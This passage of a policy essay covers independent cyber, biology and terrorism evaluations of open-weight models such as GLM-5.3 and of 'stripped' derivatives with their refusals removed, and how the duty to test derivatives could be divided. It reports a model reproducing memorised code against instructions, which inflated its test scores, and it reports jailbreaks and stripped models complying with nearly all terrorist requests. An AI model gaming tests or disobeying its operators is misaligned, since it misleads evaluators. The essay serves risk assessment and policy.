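| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

At the highest level, the model controls which instruction the program carries out next or makes the program run code the attacker chooses. The corrected score is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai reported for its own model. The institute doesn't know which of the three settings caused the difference.

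The test ran Chrome's JavaScript engine by itself, without the protections that surround it in a real browser. All the bugs were already known, so GLM-5.3 may have seen the fixes, or even working exploits, during training. But the institute also warned that a test can miss capabilities that would appear under a different set-up, since people who run an open-weight model can change its tools and instructions as they like.

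The Japanese results also show how quickly an assessment can become outdated. On 2 October the institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August.

Irregular used 13 harder scenarios that draw on real incidents. The model has to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 using the official weights, and that the model completed three scenarios at least once and refused nothing. This was the firm's best result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's closed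 GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical. Counting a single success is suitable when an attacker can keep trying, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. A high score on any test built on public code may therefore reflect recall more than skill at finding new flaws. These findings don't cast doubt on the three completed attacks.

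### Biology

Little has been published about how leading open-weight models perform in independent biology tests. UK AISI has evaluated leading AI systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's July comparison of open and closed models covered only cyber. CAISI's agreements with the major American laboratories extend to biosecurity and chemical weapons, so government testers may know more than they publish.

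For its July report, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy. It measured detail by counting relevant keywords, so an answer with the right vocabulary and the wrong procedure could score well. Someone who trains GLM-5.2 on virology papers can learn from the report how readily the original model answers such questions, but not how accurate its answers were. They would need that accuracy baseline to judge whether the training had made the model more dangerous.

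More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). For biology, the statement calls for studies of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Without such thresholds, an evaluator who measured a modest increase would have no agreed way to decide whether it was too much.

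### A terrorism benchmark with two stripped models

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, published in July 2026, is a rare public test that includes derivatives. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Each response answered a single request, with no follow-up questions and no second attempt after a refusal. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified.

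Testers made requests that stated a harmful purpose, stated no purpose, or claimed to be for research. Models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a warning and then answered in full. A crude automatic test that checks for an apology in the first sentence would count these as refusals.

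The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, far above the 42% average for requests presented as research. The pilot is therefore good evidence that some stripped models in circulation do what their makers advertise. If the testers divided the responses evenly, each model gave about 92 responses, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

The pilot allowed no second attempts, so it probably overstates how much stripping matters to a determined user. It better reflects what an impulsive or unskilled user would get by asking once and giving up.

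The compliance rates don't measure how capable the stripped models are, because stripping sometimes damages a model, and a small model may answer every question but do so badly. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift by running equivalent web searches and grading what each model added. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Nine of the 27 models produced accurate, usable material on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, but that count doesn't separate biological weapons from the others.

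To find out whether a model stripped of its safeguards is more capable as well as less likely to refuse, testers could compare its answers with its parent's, using only requests that both models answered. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the grades matched, the modification would have changed only the model's tendency to refuse.

### Why evaluators cannot test every derivative

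Computing costs are not the main obstacle, at least for hacking. The Japanese institute's full run of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in usage fees and took 74 hours. Modifiers were publishing 338 original stripped models a month by early 2026, so at the same price:

338 models × $679 = about $230,000 a month

About 35 parallel runs going around the clock could keep up. The actual compute needed would be lower, since many stripped models are small.

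Making sure the scores are valid is harder. The Japanese staff's first result for GLM-5.3 was 0.61, though the model could earn 8.34. They had good reason to doubt the first score because others had already reported that the model was good at hacking. Evaluators would have no such expectations for an obscure derivative. Its maker may also have changed its message format or damaged its ability to use tools, and either could produce a misleadingly low score. An automated programme would therefore pass some dangerous models unless people read the logs. In biology, specialists would have to read the answers too.

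Even the parent's score varies between evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% and then 21.0% on ExploitBench in the two Japanese runs, 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment. A derivative that scored 23% could look better or worse than its parent, depending on which figure the evaluator chose. Evaluators would need to run both models with the same settings, which roughly doubles the testing required for a single derivative, although they could reuse the parent's result for the rest of its family.

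### How to choose

A small budget is probably best spent on one worst-case test for each leading model family, covering both hacking and biology. The result would give an estimated upper limit on the risk from the thousands of derivatives made with less effort. Bengio and colleagues want this kind of testing done before a model is released.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it could have retrained the model, but it didn't test any version without the trained-in refusals. For that reason, it described its safeguard results as a lower bound. CAISI ran a compressed version, the one Z.ai seems to serve, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that nothing had gone wrong. A redistributor could make the same check on a compressed copy without any expertise in weapons or hacking.

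The accuracy of a ceiling depends on the training methods used to estimate it. Z.ai writes on its page for GLM-5.3 that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The company adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". In the Japanese test, the number of tasks at the highest level rose from zero with GLM-5.2 to eight with GLM-5.3. An evaluator who had retrained GLM-5.2 in June with weaker methods would probably have set its ceiling too low.

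Few modifiers have Z.ai's resources, so this doesn't mean hobbyists could have made GLM-5.3. But evaluators should retest an older model family when someone publishes a much better training method or data set, or when a developer gets far more capability than expected from an already public base model.

Evaluators can use random sampling to check whether the ceiling holds. Sampling can reveal that a common kind of fine-tuning raises capability more than expected, but it is a poor way to find a rare specialist model. Suppose a family has 3,353 derivatives, the number the NICT researchers found for one model, and five of them are far more dangerous than the rest. A random sample of 100 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of the five. If all 100 scored below the ceiling, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the family exceeded it, but that could still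 be up to 100 models.

Evaluators need criteria for when to test a derivative if they are to find that model. AISI already has one for original models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. For derivatives, the most useful early sign is the advertised purpose, because it is available on the day of upload and a company selling a hacking model can't easily hide it. If a hobbyist leaves the purpose off the model's page, evaluators might still find the model through its download count, but only after it has spread.

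A model's need for data-centre hardware is a weak reason not to test it, because attackers have put open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts, according to 日本時事新聞.

Triggers work better with a cheap screening test. Ten ExploitBench tasks would cost about $166 at the Japanese institute's average, and an evaluator could reserve the full assessment for derivatives that clearly outscore the original model. For biology, evaluators could screen with a knowledge test, and specialists could then examine only the models whose scores had risen. Derivatives of weak models could skip the screening unless their makers had trained them on specialist data.

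### Restricted tests, money and interests

Evaluators differ on whether to keep their tests secret. CAISI's biology questions are private, while ExploitBench is public. Because anyone can use ExploitBench, the Japanese institute could compare its score with Z.ai's and CAISI's. If it had used a private test in October, it would have had less to compare its mistaken first result with. Evaluators have to weigh the benefit of comparison against the risk of tests leaking into training data and, in biology, the hazard of the questions themselves.

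Open weights offer a partial solution, because the evaluator can download the model and keep the questions private. Someone who fine-tunes a model would submit a link and get back a score without seeing the test. The evaluator would have to limit repeat submissions, or somebody could use the scores to train a better hacking model. This wouldn't help outside researchers who want to check the test, who would need supervised access, perhaps on the evaluator's machines.

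Evaluators also need money to pay staff. Tech Against Terrorism funded its own pilot, which was deliberately small. Charging modifiers a fee would drive away hobbyists and make the evaluator depend on customers who want a reassuring result. Private evaluators that test a developer's models have a similar incentive to please that developer if they want more of its business.

Public funding avoids that problem but brings others. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its charts compare American models with Chinese ones. It tested the safeguards of closed American models with their outside filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters. That matches normal use, but like Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 and Claude, it partly measures how the companies distribute their models. There is less reason to suspect bias against Z.ai in the capability results, since Z.ai's own ExploitBench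 score for GLM-5.3 falls between the Japanese score and CAISI's. Governments can also lose interest in testing. The federal review created in June 2026 is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so CAISI's testing of them depends largely on its priorities and budget.

### When a published result advertises a dangerous model

When CAISI named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, it told attackers as well as defenders which model to download. The added harm was probably small, because Z.ai was already promoting the model's abilities. Defenders also gained information they could use. The Japanese institute suggests that companies combine such results with existing information about software flaws to decide what to fix first, but it hasn't tested whether this improves their decisions.

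The balance of benefit and risk from publishing results is worse for an obscure derivative. If an evaluator tested 500 of them and published a ranking, criminals could choose the top entry without testing any themselves. Modifiers might compete for the top position, and a company selling an offensive model could advertise its score. Software researchers face a similar problem with newly found flaws, and usually tell the maker privately so that it can release a fix before they publish. No one can fix weights that people have already downloaded. The nearest equivalent is to tell the hosting platform and the original developer first, and give the platform time to decide whether to remove the model or restrict access.

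Evaluators could then publish results for a whole family without naming the worst derivative. For example, they could report that three of 40 specialist fine-tunes exceeded the original's ceiling, and describe in general terms the training those three shared. Other modifiers would learn which kinds of training warrant a test, and original developers would learn what their own worst-case tests had missed. But a hospital or software firm couldn't look up the model it wanted to use, and outsiders couldn't check the evaluator's work.

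An evaluator that publishes only reassuring results can still reveal which models raised concerns. If it announced which models it was testing and then reported on all but one, people would guess why. To avoid this, it would have to keep the list of models private until it had decided what to publish, or delay every report by the same amount. But with a private list, a modifier who doesn't know about the test can't explain an odd result or correct a faulty set-up before the evaluator reaches a conclusion.

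## How the duty to assess could be divided

The evaluators who tested open-weight models in 2026 chose which ones to examine, and they did not have to test any derivatives. Whether anyone should have to test them depends on what makes a person or company responsible for a risk, and people use "responsible" in at least four ways.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a ship's captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship. The captain was responsible for the passengers because looking after them was the captain's job, responsible for the wreck because the captain caused it, and legally responsible because a court imposed liability. Doctors found the captain sane, and so responsible in the sense of being fit to answer for those actions.

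For a derivative, the four kinds are roughly these:

- causing the risk, by making a model more capable or more willing to do harm
- being liable for the risk, which means paying or facing punishment if harm follows
- having the duty to assess the risk, because a law, contract or role assigns that job
- being able to assess the risk, which takes expertise, equipment, legal cover and access to the model

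Ability in this list requires more than Hart's "capacity", which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) explains with examples such as rational thought and voluntary choice. A hobbyist can think rationally and choose voluntarily but still can't tell whether a model's virology advice is correct.

The developer of a closed model usually has all four kinds of responsibility. With derivatives, they can be split among several parties. Suppose a hobbyist trains a leading open model on pathogen research, and a company sells access to the result. The hobbyist raised the risk, the company is the easiest to sue, and the original developer or a government institute is best able to test the derivative. Usually none of them has a duty to test it, and each has a genuine reason for not doing so: the hobbyist doesn't know how, the company didn't make the model, the developer has never heard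 of the derivative, and the institute is busy testing another model.

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) calls part of this problem "liability fragmentation" and blames legal frameworks that treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, even though it can change what the model does. The knowledge needed for a good test is also split between the original developer and the modifier. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that a modifier may know little about how the developer built the model, while the developer can't predict every modification.

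### Whoever controls the step

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, because it decides when to publish a fix. Buytaert once wanted something like drug approval for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences.

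The best argument for this principle is that a test is useful only if someone can act on it. An original developer can keep its weights private after a bad result, and a company can decline to sell access. A university that tested the same model could only publish a warning.

The counterexample is the hobbyist with the pathogen model, who fully controls the upload but has no way to judge whether to go ahead. Buytaert also leaves this person's duties unclear. The essay mentions teams that fine-tune models, but its final list assigns duties to model creators, distributors, product builders and users. If people who modify models count as creators, they have a duty to test that they often can't carry out. Otherwise, nobody has that duty at the modification stage.

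### Whoever can assess at least cost

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place costs on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. The same reasoning would give the duty to assess to whoever can do it well for the least money, which usually means the original developer. If a worst-case test costs $1 million (an invented figure) and the model has 3,353 derivatives, as one model in the NICT study did, then:

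$1,000,000 ÷ 3,353 derivatives = about $298 per derivative

No modifier could buy a serious biology assessment for $298.

But the cheapest competent assessor may have no connection to the model. Anthropic had the staff, the tests and its own stripped copy of GLM-5.3, so it could probably have assessed other people's hacking derivatives of that model more cheaply than almost anyone. It would be strange to require Anthropic to test a rival's derivatives for free, and stranger to let it decide which of them the public may have. Assigning the duty to the cheapest competent assessor would also give companies a reason not to become good at testing.

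Williams and colleagues suggest that the original developer build a safety margin, or "buffer", into its assessment and publish the point at which a modification exceeds it. The modifier would then only have to check whether the new model passes that point. This works only if the developer has measured where that point is. American food law similarly requires the maker of an additive to tell food companies how to use it within safe limits.

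### Whoever made the dangerous change

Aviation regulators require whoever modifies an aircraft to assess the change. As Williams and colleagues describe, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate. The company has to test the wingtips and show that they are compatible with the rest of the aircraft. Minor changes get lighter treatment, and a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. The reasoning carries over well to models, because the modifier knows what changed and decided to change it.

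Williams and colleagues sketch a rule that would apply only to derivatives of AI models that are already regulated. Modifiers would have to register with an authority if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. They would then have to show either that the original safety argument still held or that they had dealt with the new risk. They could be exempt if the original developer had already shown that the model was safe enough without its safeguards.

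It isn't always clear who made the dangerous change, though. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit software flaws, and other people removed its refusals. Z.ai can point out that its own version refused most harmful requests, to which the others can reply that they added no new skills. Aircraft modifiers are also few and easy to identify, and a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Putting the duty on modifiers alone could even make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of an original developer and a company that adapts its product. The two share the revenue, and each decides how much to spend on safety. In a simple version with invented numbers, the developer adds an amount of safety *a* and the modifier adds *b*:

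developer's profit = 2 × (*a* + *b*) − *a*²

modifier's profit = 2 × (*a* + *b*) − *b*²

Safer products earn more, and both parties share that gain equally, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Left alone, each party adds one unit, because any more would cost more than it earns.

| Rule | Developer adds | Modifier adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
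| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Modifier must bring the total to at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must add at least 1.2, and modifier must bring the total to at least 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

When only the modifier has a duty, the developer knows that the modifier will have to reach 1.8, so it spends nothing. The total falls below what the two would have achieved without a rule. When both have a duty, the product is safer and both earn more, because each can count on the other to contribute.

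In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Laufer compares placing the whole duty on one party to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer thinks policymakers should ask what each party needs to contribute, and that it is a mistake to look for the one party best placed to prevent harm.

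The result applies better to a company that licenses a model than to a hobbyist. Z.ai gets no share of revenue from a free merge, and a hobbyist can't make up for a developer's missing biology tests by spending a little more. The backfiring also depends on the rule being weak, requiring no more safety than the parties would have reached anyway. Still, original developers could easily treat a duty on modifiers as a reason to do less worst-case testing, and nobody downstream could replace that testing cheaply.

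### Whoever profits

A company that makes money from a derivative can pay for a test out of its revenue, and it seems fair that those who benefit should bear the cost of checking for harm. Regulators can also find the company, and the company can stop selling the derivative if the test goes badly.

But some of the most worrying derivatives are free. If a hobbyist publishes a capable virology fine-tune for free, nobody profits directly, so nobody has to test it, while a small firm that sells a summariser of medical notes must test its model. Counting indirect profit doesn't help much, because the duty might then extend to Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone involved. Williams and colleagues considered limiting duties to modifiers above a certain size or revenue, and found that these thresholds are easy to measure but a poor guide to risk.

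Current European law doesn't follow the profit principle either. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company that only modestly fine-tunes a model and sells it as a chatbot under its own brand takes on duties for the chatbot but not those of a model provider.

### What the published proposals rely on

The main proposals agree that the original developer should test before release. They differ in what they ask of everyone else.

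Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024 and published the results as guidance. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, gives original developers primary responsibility for misuse evaluations. It gives modifiers and app developers a secondary role, which the workshop thought worth exploring. Hosting platforms could review a model's documentation before upload to see whether anyone had tested the model properly. However, Srikumar and colleagues worried that these reviews would work poorly for software that changes constantly, and might turn a host into a publisher. They also warned that with so many parties involved, responsibility could be "falling through the cracks".

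The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, focuses on the moment of release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of access. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, under a system similar to UK Biobank's for genetic and health records. Others might use it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay private. Government institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would develop the thresholds.

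Özcan and colleagues wanted common thresholds because companies were making inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek released an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and the same two colleagues object in a shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that release decisions rest solely on the developer's judgment. The proposed tiers would limit who could modify the most dangerous models, but the proposal doesn't assign anyone to test derivatives of the models that stay open.

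Hadley wants developers to test whether their safeguards can be removed, and would also give duties to hosting platforms, infrastructure companies and inference providers. Inference providers would look into customers who run models at scale with their safeguards removed. Because this checks the customer, someone else would still have to measure what the model can do.

| Proposal | Who would assess | Principle it mainly relies on |
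|---|---|---|
| Srikumar and colleagues | Original developer first, then modifiers and app developers | Control, adjusted for who is best placed to act |
| Özcan and colleagues | Original developer, against thresholds from institutes and specialists | Control over release |
| Hadley | Original developer; platforms and providers would make other checks | Control at each stage |
| Buytaert | Original developer; others would answer for their own decisions | Control at each stage |
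| Williams and colleagues | Original developer now, some modifiers later if harm warrants it | Control, then the dangerous change |
| Zhang | Whoever fine-tunes, under a continuing duty of care | Control over the change |

Control appears in every row, probably because it suits original developers, who can both test and act on the results. Least cost supports the same choice, though no proposal states it as the reason. None relies mainly on profit. The proposals differ mainly over the modifier's duties. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models in 2025, and wanted regulators to investigate whether modified versions were behind future incidents before imposing duties.

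### A merged biology model

Imagine two derivatives of the same open-weight model: a stripped model, and one that a university group has trained on biology papers and that still refuses dangerous requests. A hobbyist merges the two and uploads the result on 1 March. On 3 March a redistributor compresses it to fit on a gaming computer, and on 1 April a company begins selling access.

The case is invented, but its steps are common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted hundreds of merges and thousands of compressed copies. In this example, the merged model keeps the biology training and loses the refusals, though merging doesn't always have that result.

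| Principle | Who must test | When | What is still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The hobbyist, then the company | Before 1 March, then before 1 April | The hobbyist can't judge the answers |
| Least cost | The original developer | Before releasing the original weights | Training data better than the developer's testers had |
| Dangerous change | The hobbyist, on the most natural reading | Before 1 March | The hobbyist can't judge the answers, and may blame the makers of the two parents |
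| Profit | The company | Before 1 April | A month of free downloads |

The least-cost principle works surprisingly well here. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it on biology. The hobbyist's merge combines close to the same two changes. A developer that had run such a test properly would already have a good estimate of the danger, and the hobbyist could compare the university's training data with the data in the published test. If the developer never ran one, the principle doesn't help on 1 March, because the easiest time to assess has passed.

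Under the profit principle, the duty falls to a company that can afford specialists, but the assessment comes too late. If the company gets an alarming result in late March and drops its plans, the compressed copy will already have been available to anyone with a gaming computer for more than three weeks.

Under the control principle, the redistributor also has a small duty. Because it decides whether to publish the copy, it should pass on what the hobbyist disclosed and check that compression hasn't changed the scores. It is no better able than the hobbyist to judge whether the biology is accurate.

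European law might not settle who has to test. The guidelines are unclear about merges, and they also don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes should be counted together, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A hobbyist who made the model in several rounds couldn't tell whether to count each round separately.

The parties could also divide the work so that each does only what it can. The hobbyist would name both parents and disclose that one is stripped and the other has extra biology training. Because of that combination, the platform would hold the upload until an evaluator had compared the model with the original developer's published limits and, if it went beyond them, tested it. The redistributor would copy the disclosure, and the company would ask for the evaluator's result before selling access. European food businesses already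 keep records of this kind on who supplied them and whom they supplied, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions.

This rule would still miss hobbyists who lie about a merged model's parent models or upload it to a site without the rule. It would also miss merges that people never publish. If the evaluator takes three months to reply, many hobbyists will stop asking.

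### The argument against gatekeepers

Holding the upload makes the platform and the evaluator gatekeepers. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, thinks nobody should have that power. He told NPR that AI is a tool for processing and finding information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because people can use tools for anything. He argues that if only powerful organisations have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever", Michigan Public reports.

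This is a serious argument even for someone who dislikes stripped models. Governments and large AI companies can use models without refusals internally, where hosting platforms' policies don't affect them. If such models become important for security, research or political organising, a rule that binds only the public will widen the gap between the public and these institutions. The people who decide which requests are too dangerous will also have interests of their own. Buytaert, who favours regulation, shares some of this worry and warns that rules only the largest laboratories can meet would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

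Researchers' more practical objection is that misuse assessment itself depends on models that don't refuse. Defenders need models that will analyse real attacks, as Hugging Face found during the July intrusion into its systems. Verified access could also shut out independent researchers, who often find problems that institutions overlook.

One reply is that an evaluator could publish its assessment of a model and leave the model online. The public would then have more information than it has now. Weidmann could fairly respond that governments and platforms will use bad results to justify removals.

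Another reply is to apply the same duty to closed models. Buytaert reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open-weight models and supported mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Equal testing would remove some of the unfairness, though a company could still use its own model without refusals after the test, and a government could exempt itself.

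The search-engine comparison also overlooks important differences. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some models with their safeguards removed respond with cheerful encouragement to a user who wants to build a bomb, according to Michigan Public. Hunter worries about the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to. A search engine won't correct a failed experiment or carry out a network attack by itself.

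Who gains power from public access to a model depends on what the model can do. Access to a model that writes well or analyses data gives ordinary people some of what large organisations have, but access to one that makes it much easier to cause an epidemic would mostly benefit the few people who want to cause one and leave everyone else worse off. Poorer people, with worse healthcare and less protection, would probably suffer most.

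This reply supports restrictions only on models with extreme capabilities. Most stripped models are far less capable, so a capability threshold would exempt them. It wouldn't fully satisfy Weidmann, because the models above the threshold are also the ones that give their owners the most power.

The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence of safety before a model's weights become public. Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. If the hobbyist's merged model went through a trial like the one with novices in 2025 and the result was just as uncertain, the model would not meet Özcan and colleagues' standard for release, but a government could not block it under Buytaert's.

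Uncertain results like that will be common in biology. The case for the stricter standard is that a platform can postpone a release but can't undo one. For a merge like this one, though, the second half of Buytaert's test is hard to meet, because both parent models are already public and anyone who has them can repeat the hobbyist's merge. A stricter standard would do more good earlier, when the original developer still has the only copy of the weights.
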